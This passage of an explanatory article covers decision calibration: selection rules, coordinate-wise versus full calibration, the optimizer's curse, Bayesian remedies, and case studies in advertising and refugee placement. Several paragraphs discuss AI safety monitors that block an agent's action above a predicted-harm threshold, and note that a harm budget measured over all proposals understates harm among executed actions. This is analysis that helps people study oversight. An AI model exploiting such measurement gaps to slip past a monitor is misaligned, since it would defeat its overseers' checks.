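# Decision calibration: when an agent's predictions stay accurate for the actions it chooses

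## What do "calibrated" and "selection rule" mean?

Predictions are decision-calibrated, roughly, when they are right on average within each group of cases in which the user takes the same action. A doctor's risk estimates would have to be right on average both for the patients she treats and for those she sends home. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for machine-learning models whose makers do not know what their customers will do with the output. The idea is older and comes largely from weather forecasting, where statisticians check whether it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster can pass weaker versions of that check and still mislead the people who act on the forecasts, because their choices sort the cases into groups that nobody checked.

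### Calibration

A predictor is a function p that takes the available information x about a case and returns a prediction p(x). For rain, x might be this morning's temperature and air pressure at a few stations, and p(x) the probability of rain tomorrow. The outcome Y is what then happens, 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Y depends on what counts as rain. The US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* defines rain as at least 0.01 inch falling at a given point within a stated period.

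The other ingredient is an average over part of the cases. E[Y | A] stands for the average of Y over only those cases in which A is true. If forty days had a forecast of 30% and it rained on twelve of them, the average outcome given that forecast is 12/40, or 0.3. A predictor has full calibration when this works out for every value v that it ever gives:

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the same condition as a plot, with the forecast probability on one axis and the observed frequency of rain on the other. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The definition also applies when the prediction is a vector, such as the probabilities of rain, snow and dry weather. The average then runs over all cases with exactly that vector. The condition is also called perfect calibration or, for vectors of probabilities, distribution calibration.

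Real forecasts are only partly calibrated. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, while those below 0.3 and above 0.9 were not. Software can be further from calibrated, since a number between 0 and 1 need not behave like a frequency at all. In *Look Before You Restore* (2026), an AI agent repairs damaged images step by step, and a model estimates the probability that a repair will do harm. According to the appendix, an estimate of 0.2 "should not be read as a 20% harm rate", because nobody had recalibrated the model's output.

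Full calibration is demanding in one way, but a forecaster can achieve it easily without being informative. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces 30% every day. Then v is always 30%, and it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. The forecaster is fully calibrated but only tells people how often it rains in the town, which they could look up in an almanac. Dawid mentions this forecaster in passing. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) notes that the constant forecast and the true probability given everything observed are both calibrated, but only the second is informative.

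People can take calibrated predictions at face value, but the predictions may not distinguish finely between cases. Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow, one at 60% and the other at 30%, without either being wrong, because the two numbers are averages over different groups of days (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives the example of the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors quoted to Angelina Jolie. That figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have arrived at another one.

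### Selection rules and selected sets

An agent here is whoever or whatever chooses, be it a person, a hospital or a program. It has a set of actions, and a payoff u(a, y) for taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. A selection rule is the function by which it gets from predictions, and perhaps other information, to an action. The most natural one is the best response, which takes the action with the highest expected payoff on the supposition that the prediction is correct. For a rain forecast of v, that means comparing

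v · u(a, 1) + (1 − v) · u(a, 0)

across the actions and taking the largest.

Gopalan and Hu work this through for an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1, being caught without it in the rain costs 0.9, and the other two combinations cost nothing. At a forecast of v, carrying has an expected cost of 0.1 · (1 − v) and leaving it at home 0.9 · v. The two are equal at v = 0.1, so the best response is to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. (For users of The Weather Channel this was an unlucky place for a threshold, since it fell in the range where Bickel and Kim found the forecasts poorly calibrated.)

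With the same losses, an agent that best-responds to the constant forecaster's 30% carries an umbrella every day and loses 0.1 on the 70% of days that are dry, an average of 0.07 a day. Suppose a calibrated forecaster instead announces 2% on half the days and 58% on the other half. The agent then leaves the umbrella at home on the 2% days, with an average loss of 0.018, and carries it on the 58% days, with an average loss of 0.042, so its overall average loss is 0.03 a day. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* also compares predictors by the expected payoff of an agent that best-responds to them.

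Many selection rules in practice are simple cutoffs, such as "act if the predicted risk is below 5%." This rule is the best response for an agent that gains 1 from acting safely, loses 19 from acting when harm follows, and gets 0 for holding back. If the predicted risk is v, the expected payoff of acting is 1 − 20v, which is positive exactly when v is below 0.05. A cutoff that an agent adopts without considering payoffs, for example because a regulator or a manager set it, is also a selection rule. Designers of AI systems use cutoffs too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate AI that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will lead to harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *CORA* (2026) describes a comparable safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone.

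Any such rule cuts the cases into selected sets, one for each action. The selected set for "act" contains the cases in which the rule picks acting, and the selected set for "hold back" contains the rest. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and a fully calibrated predictor:

| Predicted risk | Cases | Cases in which acting would do harm | Action under the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | act |
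| 4% | 250 | 10 | act |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | hold back |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | hold back |

The selected set for "act" has 750 cases and 15 harms, a rate of 2%. The rate would be 7% over all 1,000 cases. The rule is therefore useful because it lowers the harm rate, but it also makes 7% the wrong figure for how the agent's own actions turn out.

A rate over all cases is easy to confuse with a rate within a selected set. *CORA*'s method picks its threshold so that the expected share of all cases in which the agent both executes an action and does harm stays within a budget, say 1%. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, executes 100 of them and does harm with 10. The harm rate is 1% over all proposed actions, which meets the budget, but 10% within the selected set of executed actions.

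### Self-assessed and realised payoff

An agent can estimate its average payoff before it sees any outcomes. For each case, it uses its prediction to compute the expected payoff of the action its rule picks. The average of these expected payoffs is its self-assessed payoff. The realised payoff is the average payoff the chosen actions actually bring. Zhao and colleagues call the corresponding quantities the simulated loss and the true loss.

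In the table, with payoffs of 1, −19 and 0, the agent expects 0.8 from each of the 500 cases at 1% and 0.2 from each of the 250 at 4%, which is 450 in total, or 0.45 per case over all 1,000. The actual payoff is the same, since 735 actions go well and 15 do harm, which gives 735 − 285 = 450. Now suppose the predictor is wrong only about the cases it puts at 4%, which really carry a risk of 8%. The agent still expects 450, but it does harm 25 times instead of 15 and gets 725 − 475 = 250.

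The agreement in the first case follows from full calibration. An agent whose rule depends only on the prediction takes the same action in every case with a given prediction v. Under full calibration the average outcome in those cases is v, so the payoff the agent computed from v is the payoff it gets on average. If the action is the best response to v, no other action would have done better on those cases, because the best response is by definition the best action when the average outcome is v. Adding up over all values of v gives two guarantees, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises" and "no regrets". Gopalan and Hu also prove a converse, that if best-responding to the predictions is the optimal way to use them in every possible decision problem, the predictor must be fully calibrated.

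Both guarantees hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues caution against reading them as promises about individual decisions, and a patient with a calibrated 4% risk may belong to a subgroup whose risk is far higher. The guarantees also require full calibration and a selection rule that uses only the prediction. These are strong conditions, because full calibration takes impractical amounts of data when there are many possible outcomes, and real agents often know things that the predictor does not. The central question is therefore when the self-assessed and realised payoffs of an agent that acts on predictions are equal on average, and how weak the requirements on the predictor can be while keeping them equal.

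### The assumption of linear payoffs

Nearly all of the theory assumes that payoffs are linear in the quantity that the predictor predicts. For each action, the payoff is then a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of that quantity (with a vector, one multiple for each entry). The assumption matters because it lets averages stand in for individual outcomes. On a selected set where the agent takes action a and the outcome is 0 or 1, the average self-assessed payoff minus the average realised payoff is

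(u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)) × (average prediction − average outcome)

and nothing else about the set makes any difference. In the example with the faulty 4% prediction, the average prediction among the 750 chosen cases is 2% and the average outcome about 3.3%. Multiplying the difference by −20 gives a shortfall of about 0.27 per action, and 750 of those make up the missing 200.

Probability forecasts satisfy the assumption automatically. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, note that when the predictor gives a probability for each possible outcome, the expected payoff of an action is the sum of each probability times the payoff in that outcome. That sum is linear in the probabilities whatever the payoffs are, so an agent that especially wants to avoid large losses can give them very low payoffs and still satisfy the assumption.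 The assumption fails if the agent instead maximises, say, the payoff it is 95% sure to reach, because that figure is not linear in the probabilities.

The payoff can fail to be linear in the prediction when the prediction is a single quantity. For example, suppose a farmer's field floods above 30 mm of rain and a calibrated forecast is 20 mm. The days with that forecast may all bring 20 mm, or half may bring nothing and half 40 mm. The average is the same in both cases, but the field floods only in the second. The usual fix is to predict more quantities about the outcome, such as the probability of rain above 30 mm, until the payoff is linear in the full list of predictions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, warn that for many practical classes of payoffs this list has to be exponentially long.

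The standard set-up also assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. If stakes vary from case to case, calibration over all cases with the same forecast may not be enough, since the forecasts could be too low on the days when getting wet does the most harm. Höltgen's version of the result allows for varying stakes by requiring that, within each set of cases with equal utility, the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. The sum of the agent's expected utilities then equals the total utility it receives.

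### Predicting the state or predicting the value of each action

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts carrying an umbrella with doing a rain dance. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so a prediction of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one. A policymaker deciding on a rain dance needs to know whether the dance causes rain, which means comparing how likely rain is with it and without it.

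They had to apply this distinction carefully in their own study, which predicted which elderly Americans would die too soon after a hip or knee replacement to benefit from it. They wanted a measure of life expectancy that the surgery itself did not alter. They therefore left out deaths in the first month, some of which may have resulted from complications of the operation, and predicted death in months one to twelve.

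When actions do change what happens, the predictor can estimate the payoff of each action instead of the state of the world. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, a procedure Noarov and colleagues call "predict-then-act". The prediction is a vector with one entry per action, and each action's payoff is its own entry, so linearity holds trivially. Full calibration then means calibration given the entire vector of estimates, and checking each entry on its own is a weaker test.

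The 5% rule belongs here whenever the action itself creates the risk, as with the safeguards on AI agents. These choices are also harder to score than the choice about an umbrella, because an agent that blocks an action as too risky doesn't find out whether the action would have done any harm. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home knows by evening whether it rained, and can score both choices.

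## Why can calibrated predictions be wrong about the actions an agent chooses?

An agent that predicts the payoff of each action and takes the highest can be wrong on average about the actions it chooses. This can happen even if the predictions for each action, checked separately, are right on average at every value they take. An example with two actions and two kinds of case shows why.

### An example with two actions

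Suppose a doctor has two drugs for an illness that is severe in half of patients and mild in the other half. The payoff is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, so the values below are cure rates.

| Case | Action 1 (drug 1), predicted | Action 1, true average | Action 2 (drug 2), predicted | Action 2, true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

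Perhaps the trial of drug 2 recorded severity but the trial of drug 1 did not, so every patient gets the same prediction for drug 1.

Each drug's predictions are calibrated. The prediction for drug 1 is 0.5 for everyone, and if everyone took it, the cure rate would be (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. The predictions for drug 2 are 0.4 for severe patients and 0.6 for mild patients, and the drug cures 40% and 60% of them, respectively.

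The doctor gives each patient the drug with the higher predicted cure rate, which is drug 1 for severe patients (0.5 against 0.4) and drug 2 for mild patients (0.6 against 0.5). She expects to cure (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 55% of patients but cures (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 40%. If she had ignored the predictions and given everyone the same drug, she would have cured 50% with either one.

She picks the worse drug for each group. Giving drug 2 to severe patients and drug 1 to mild ones would cure (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 60% of patients, the most possible with these drugs. More data of the same kind would not help her, because the example already assumes that every average is exact.

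### Where the error comes from

Drug 1's prediction is 0.3 too high for severe patients and 0.3 too low for mild ones. It is still calibrated, because the two errors cancel out over all the patients with a prediction of 0.5. They no longer cancel out when the doctor gives drug 1 only to the severe patients. Drug 2's predictions are correct in both groups, so the whole shortfall of 0.15 comes from drug 1's error of 0.3 on the severe half of the patients.

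The doctor sorts patients by drug 2's prediction, since drug 1's is always 0.5. A prediction of 0.4 for drug 2 means that the patient is severely ill, and drug 1 works badly in severe illness. Her choice therefore depends on severity, which affects drug 1's value but isn't reflected in drug 1's prediction. The predictor has only coordinate-wise calibration, which means that each drug's predictions are calibrated separately. Checking for full calibration would have exposed the problem, because among patients with the prediction pair (0.5, 0.4), the average outcomes are (0.2, 0.4).

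Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give an identity that measures the effect. Take a single action, and let R be the outcome minus the prediction and A be 1 when the agent selects the action and 0 when it doesn't. If R averages zero over all cases, then

E[R | A = 1] = Cov(R, A) / Pr(A = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when R tends to be high in the cases where A is 1. The derivation is short. The average of R · A equals Pr(A = 1) times the average of R over the selected cases, and it also equals the covariance, because R averages zero. For drug 1, R is −0.3 when the doctor selects it and +0.3 when she doesn't, so the covariance is −0.15. Dividing by 1/2 gives −0.3. Applied separately at each value of the prediction, the identity implies that a calibrated prediction stays calibrated on the selected cases exactly when selection is uncorrelated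 with the errors at that value.

The covariance can have either sign. If drug 1 cured 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, the same predictions would pass the same checks, but the doctor would expect 0.55 and get (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. The predictions are coordinate-wise calibrated in both cases, so the doctor can't use that property to determine which case she is in.

The problem arises only when the agent compares at least two predictions. With one binary outcome and one probability for it, as in the umbrella example, there is no second entry to provide extra information, so a calibrated predictor is automatically fully calibrated. Coordinate-wise calibration is also enough for a decision that uses a single entry. A doctor choosing between drug 1 and an older treatment that cures 45% of all patients would give everyone drug 1, expect a cure rate of 0.5 and get it. Zhao and colleagues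 prove a version of this for classifiers, which assign a probability to each of several categories. Coordinate-wise calibration gives correct loss estimates for problems that depend only on whether the case belongs to one particular category, but not for decision problems in general.

Routine checks are unlikely to catch the error. According to Simeone, the most common measure of calibration in machine learning tests only the probability of the most likely category.

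### The optimizer's curse

The doctor's disappointment resembles a better-known effect, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value with independent, normally distributed noise that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 too high.

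The exaggeration grows with the number of options. The following values come from the standard formula for the largest of n independent normal draws:

| Number of equally good options | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it exceeds the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% |

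The exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the noise. If each estimate is an average of past trials, four times as many trials halve both the noise and the exaggeration. Increasing the number of options from 10 to 1,000 only roughly doubles the exaggeration.

The analyst's overestimate is largest when all the options have the same true value, because noise alone then decides the choice. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. Their published figures for the average overestimate were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. When the distance is one standard deviation of the noise, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. When the distance is two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option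 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21, which the original paper gave as 0.05.

The proof that the average surprise is never pleasant takes a few lines, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) walks through it (after suggesting that the curse explains slow checkout lanes and dull second dates). Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Write V for estimates and μ for true values. Then V_i is at least V_j, and μ_i is at most μ_j, so

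V_i − μ_i ≥ V_j − μ_j

The identity of j depends only on the true values, not the noise, so the right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. This holds even if the noise isn't normal or independent between options.

The curse also arises when the options are predictors. *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that has several models, each of which recommends an action and estimates its payoff. The paper points out that if the agent combines them by following the model with the highest estimate, that estimate will be biased upward even if all of the models make independent and unbiased forecasts, because the agent chose the model for its unusually high estimate.

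### The Bayesian remedy

The unbiased estimates in the optimizer's curse need not be calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, for a fixed true value, they average out to that value. They are calibrated if, for a fixed estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The estimates for the three worthless options are unbiased but far from calibrated, since an option with an estimate of 2 is always worth 0.

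Smith and Winkler's remedy, quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the true values of all the options and a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the true values given the estimates. The analyst ranks the options by their means under this distribution, called posterior means, instead of by the raw estimates.

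In the simplest version the true values are independent and normal with mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ². The posterior mean of an option with estimate V is

m + w · (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

so the analyst moves every estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the noise is larger. Take three options with m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, so that w is 1/2. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20. The posterior mean of that option averages 0.60, and so does its true value. An analyst who reports the raw estimate promises twice what the option delivers, and one who reports the posterior mean is right on average.

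In this case both analysts pick the same option, because halving all the estimates doesn't change their order. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1.0. An estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 has w = 1/5 and shrinks to 0.6, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

The remedy works because each option's posterior mean is its average true value given all of the estimates. The estimates determine the choice, so for any given set of estimates, the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean on average. Since this holds for every possible set of estimates, the expected disappointment is zero.

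The analyst needs to condition on the whole list of estimates. Correcting each estimate using only its own track record yields coordinate-wise calibration, which can fail, as the two-drug example shows. A Bayesian doctor who knew how severity affects both drugs would see the 0.4 for drug 2, infer that the patient is severely ill, and lower her estimate for drug 1 from 0.5 to 0.2. The simple formula can skip this step only because it assumes that the options' true values and noise are independent.

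The proof holds for any prior because it computes the average according to that same prior. It therefore shows only that the analyst will not expect to be disappointed, and she still may be if her prior is wrong. Suppose that in the example with three options she takes the variance of the true values to be 4 when it is really 1. She then uses w = 4/5, expects 0.96 on average from her choice and gets 0.60, so the remedy has removed less than half of the original exaggeration. Simeone likewise says that the expected payoff under Bayesian predictions in general is a reliable estimate if the model and the prior are valid. An analyst with many similar past decisions can estimate the prior from how they turned out, but it is hard to see how she could check it for a one-off choice between very different options.

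### When ordinary calibration is enough

There are three common situations in which an agent can select on its predictions and still take them at face value.

**The predictor has full calibration, and the rule reads only the prediction.** This is the condition that made the self-assessed and realised payoffs agree under the 5% rule, and it works in the same way for vectors. If p(X) is the vector of predictions and κ the selection rule, the average error on the selected set for any action a is a weighted average of zeros:

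E[Y − p(X) | κ(p(X)) = a] = 0

The rule can even be a bad one, as long as it depends only on the vector. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) notes that weaker forms of calibration do not in general guarantee that the best response is optimal among such rules.

**The candidates are independent, and the agent selects them by their scores on one calibrated scale.** Suppose an employer scores job applicants by the probability that they are qualified and interviews the ten with the highest scores. Each applicant is an independent draw from the population on which the score is calibrated. The other applicants' scores then carry no information about whether this applicant is qualified, so

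E[Y_i | all scores] = E[Y_i | score of i] = score of i

The whole list of scores is therefore fully calibrated, and the previous proof applies. If the top ten scores average 0.9, nine of those ten applicants will be qualified on average, even if the employer picked them from a million, so there is no optimizer's curse. The noisy estimates in Smith and Winkler's example were also independent, but they were unbiased rather than calibrated.

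This guarantee holds on average over the possible pools of applicants, but it can be far off for a particular pool. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) proves this with two types of candidate. Suppose, for example, that type A candidates are always qualified, type B candidates are qualified 10% of the time, and both types are equally common. A score that can't distinguish them gives everyone 0.55 and is calibrated. An employer who wants ten qualified people on average from a pool of 100 should shortlist 10 people if they are all type A, and all 100 if they are all type B. But an employer who sees only identical scores must shortlist the same number in both pools, and so will be off by at least 45 people in one of them.

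**The predictions are correct posterior means.** This condition covers Smith and Winkler's remedy. If each prediction is the true average given everything the agent knows, the rule for choosing an action may use any of that knowledge, whereas under full calibration it may use only the predictions. As before, this works because the agent's information determines its choice, and the prediction is right on average given that information. Somani and colleagues list this among their conditions as "same-information selection".

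### What breaks these conditions

The two-drug example failed the full calibration condition because its predictions were calibrated only one entry at a time. A shared influence causes the same failure in a list of candidates. If an exam was unusually easy one year, all of that year's scores are too high, so many high scores in a pool are a reason to trust each one less.

Rules that use information beyond the prediction can break calibration even when there is only one number to calibrate. Somani and colleagues found this in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Human or automated judgments of relevance don't depend on whether anybody saw the ad, so the team could compare scores with outcomes before and after each stage of filtering. In two regions, the average gap between score and outcome was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points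 before filtering. Among the ads that survived the filters, it was 7.8 and 8.1, although the model hadn't changed. Nearly all of the increase arose among ads with similar scores. The filters had kept ads that were less relevant than their scores implied, so they must have been responding to something that the score left out.

Calibration can also fail when the cases start coming from a different source. If a recruiter starts sending only type B candidates, a candidate with a score of 0.55 has a 10% chance of being qualified, even though the scoring hasn't changed. The agent can also cause such a shift itself by choosing actions that were rare in the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which an agency can send refugees to city A or city B. A refugee's employment prospects depend on a personal trait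 and not on the city, but nearly everyone in the past went to B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, a common statistical method that favours small coefficients, gives the trait half its true effect in A. The resulting model predicts well for B, where most of the data come from, but wrongly predicts that refugees with poor prospects would do better in A. The agency therefore sends them there and expects a gain that doesn't exist. Testing the plan with a second model trained on fresh data doesn't help, because the second model makes the same mistake.

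Calibration in practice is also only approximate, and an agent that searches for the highest prediction tends to choose actions where the approximation is worst. In a numerical version of another construction by Bastani and colleagues, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to 99% of the maximum, then falls to 0 at the maximum. A straight line fitted to data from all doses is off by only about 0.01 on average. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, so the agent picks that dose, expects 0.995 and gets 0. Bastani and colleagues count such an accurate model as well calibrated. This is fair by the usual measures, which average the error over all cases, but the model is not fully calibrated, because it predicts 0.995 only at the maximum dose, where the outcome is always 0.

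To test how large the effect can be in a realistic setting, they also simulated refugees and 43 American locations, based on the data behind a well-known proposal for matching refugees to places by algorithm. In the simulation, employment depended partly on the person and partly on the place but never on the combination, so when every place was full, no reassignment could raise total employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, let an optimiser assign 1,000 new ones, and used the models to estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugees, made in the same way, range from 22% to 75%. Some types of model exaggerated the gain more than others, and their ranking changed with the settings of the simulation.

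The result shows that this way of estimating the matching algorithms' benefit would report a large gain whether or not they worked. It does not show that the real algorithms fail. The team behind one of them saw the critique before publication and produced new estimates that rely on the outcomes of refugees who had gone to the recommended places. Estimating a decision rule's benefit from a model's predictions is widespread, at least in operations research. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that learned a decision rule from data and reported its benefit. Of these, 53 estimated the benefit from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the actions.

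## What is decision calibration, and what does it promise?

Full calibration would have protected the doctor with the two drugs, but she needs much less. She uses the predictions for a single choice, so they only have to be right on average among the patients who get drug 1 and, separately, among those who get drug 2. Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that can cover many agents at once. Their typical case is a company that sells skin disease predictions to many hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, and the company doesn't know how each will decide.

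### The definition

Zhao and colleagues work with losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed, so the best response is the action with the lowest expected loss. Take a loss function ℓ(a, y) and a selection rule κ. Let Y be the real outcome, and let Ŷ be an imaginary outcome that a computer draws at random from the predicted probabilities p(X). If the forecast is 30%, Ŷ is rain with a chance of 30%. The predictor is decision-calibrated for a family of losses and a family of rules if

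E[ℓ(κ(p(X)), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(κ(p(X)), Y)]

for every loss and every rule in the two families that share the same set of actions. The left side is the simulated loss, which anyone can compute from the predictions alone. The right side is the true loss.

Usually only the family of losses is given, and the rules are the best responses to those losses. The condition then pairs every loss with every rule, so it covers a hospital that measures harm by its own loss function but uses the decision rule that is best for another hospital's. One of the two guarantees depends on including these mismatched pairs.

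Suppose a forecaster gives four different forecasts, each equally often, and two people use them to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first has the losses from before (0.1 for carrying it on a dry day, 0.9 for getting wet), which give a cutoff of 10%. The second minds the rain less, with losses of 0.4 and 0.6, which give a cutoff of 40%.

| Forecast | Actual frequency of rain | First person | Second person |
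|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | leave | leave |
| 6% | 4% | leave | leave |
| 30% | 50% | carry | leave |
| 80% | 60% | carry | carry |

None of the four forecasts matches how often it rains on the days it is given, so the forecaster is far from fully calibrated. For the first person, though, the errors cancel out. On the days when she leaves the umbrella at home, the forecasts average 4% and it rains 4% of the time. On the days when she carries it, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 55%. She therefore expects an average loss of 0.0405 and gets 0.0405. The second person expects 0.077 and gets 0.127, mostly because he trusts the 30% forecast. The forecaster is decision-calibrated for the first person's loss but not for the second's.

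### Accurate loss estimation and no regret

The first guarantee comes from applying the definition to an agent's own loss and its own best response. The simulated loss then equals the true loss, so the agent knows in advance how well it will do on average. Zhao and colleagues call this accurate loss estimation. It is useful because agents often learn outcomes late or not at all. A hospital, for example, may be unable to follow up all of its patients.

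The second guarantee is that the agent has no regret. Let κ be the best response to the agent's loss ℓ, and let κ′ be the best response to some other loss in the family. If the agent measures everything by ℓ, then

true loss of κ = simulated loss of κ ≤ simulated loss of κ′ = true loss of κ′

The inequality holds because κ always picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the prediction. Both equalities follow from the definition, and the last one uses the odd pairing of ℓ with a rule that belongs to a different loss.

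The "no regret" guarantee depends on the family of losses. Gopalan and colleagues state that under full calibration the best response does at least as well as any other function of the prediction, whereas decision calibration guarantees only that it does at least as well as the best-response rules for the other losses in the family. If the family contains only the agent's own loss, the best response is compared only with itself, so the guarantee is trivial. A company that advertises decision calibration therefore has to say which losses it covers, and a hospital has to check that its own loss is among them.

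### Which averages have to be right

The definition compares total losses, but for a large enough family it comes down to a condition on each selected set. Suppose there are K actions. Write ℓ_a for the list of losses from action a, with one entry for each possible outcome, and write Y as a list with a 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 elsewhere. The expected loss of action a under a prediction q is then the sum of each probability times the matching loss, or ⟨q, ℓ_a⟩ for short. Adding up over the actions, the simulated loss minus the true loss is

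Σ_a ⟨E[(p(X) − Y) · 1(κ(p(X)) = a)], ℓ_a⟩

where 1(…) equals 1 if the rule picks a and 0 otherwise. Now let the family contain every loss function with K actions. Because the definition pairs every loss with every rule, the lists ℓ_a can take any values while κ stays the same. The sum is zero for all of them only if

E[(p(X) − Y) · 1(κ(p(X)) = a)] = 0 for every action a

The average prediction must equal the average outcome, entry by entry, over the cases where a best-response rule chooses a given action. This must hold for each action and for every best-response rule with K actions.

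Linear inequalities define these selected sets. A prediction q leads to action a if ⟨q, ℓ_a⟩ ≤ ⟨q, ℓ_b⟩ for every other action b. With two outcomes, the boundary between two actions is a cutoff, and with three it is a straight line. The possible predictions for three outcomes form a triangle, which the agent divides into at most K pieces with straight sides. Zhao and colleagues use this linear structure to replace a search over all loss functions with a search over linear boundaries, and they build their recalibration algorithm around that search.

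Real predictors satisfy the condition only approximately. The approximate version allows a difference of up to ε times the size of the largest list ℓ_a, where a list's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Equivalently, the sizes of the biases in the K pieces must add up to at most ε.

Without the tolerance, decision calibration for all two-action problems would be equivalent to full calibration. If a predictor makes finitely many different predictions, they can be plotted as points. A straight cut can separate any outermost corner from all the other points, so the prediction at that corner has to be unbiased on its own. With that point set aside, the same argument applies to a corner of the remaining points, and so on until none are left.

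With a small tolerance, forecasts can be decision calibrated for agents with two actions without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 different forecasts between 10% and 90%, all equally often, and rain is alternately 5 percentage points more and less frequent than the forecast. Every forecast is wrong by 5 points, but the errors of neighbouring forecasts cancel. An agent with two actions switches between them at a cutoff, and the bias on either side of any cutoff, averaged over all days, is at most 0.005 percentage points.

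### Confidence, classwise and full calibration

Zhao and colleagues also show that three older kinds of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for some family of losses.

| Kind of calibration | Condition | Equivalent family of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | When the most likely category has probability v, it is correct with frequency v | The agent names a category or abstains. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong one 1, and abstaining a fixed amount between 0 and 1 |
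| Classwise | For each category, when its probability is v, it occurs with frequency v | The agent says yes or no to one category or abstains. Abstaining costs 1, and a false yes and a false no each cost a fixed amount |
| Full | When the whole list of probabilities is v, the categories occur with exactly those frequencies | All loss functions |

Classwise calibration is coordinate-wise calibration for a list of category probabilities.

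The proof for confidence calibration shows how the equivalence works. If abstaining incurs a loss of c, the best response is to name the most likely category when its probability is above 1 − c. The loss from abstaining is always c, so the agent can misestimate its loss only when it names a category. In those cases, its loss estimate is right if the average top probability equals the share of correct answers. Requiring this for every c means the two must match above every cutoff. They must then also match within every narrow band of probabilities, which is confidence calibration, because each band contains the cases above one cutoff but not above a slightly higher one.

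Suppose an agent's action is to report a list of probabilities, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its best response is to repeat the prediction, so each distinct prediction has its own selected set. Full calibration means that the predictions are unbiased on all of these sets.

Confidence calibration is enough for a hospital that lets software label the clear images and sends the rest to a dermatologist, because the hospital can work out the software's error rate in advance and choose the confidence threshold. It isn't enough for deciding whether to do a biopsy. If the prediction is 60% harmless mole, 30% wart and 10% melanoma, confidence calibration guarantees only that the 60% is accurate, and the other 40% could all be melanoma.

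Classwise calibration would be enough for that biopsy, but not for a treatment that works against two kinds of cancer. In the following example, the four groups are the same size, and each cell shows the predicted percentage, then the actual one.

| Group | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Mole | Wart | Either cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 50 | 30 / 50 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 60 / 100 |
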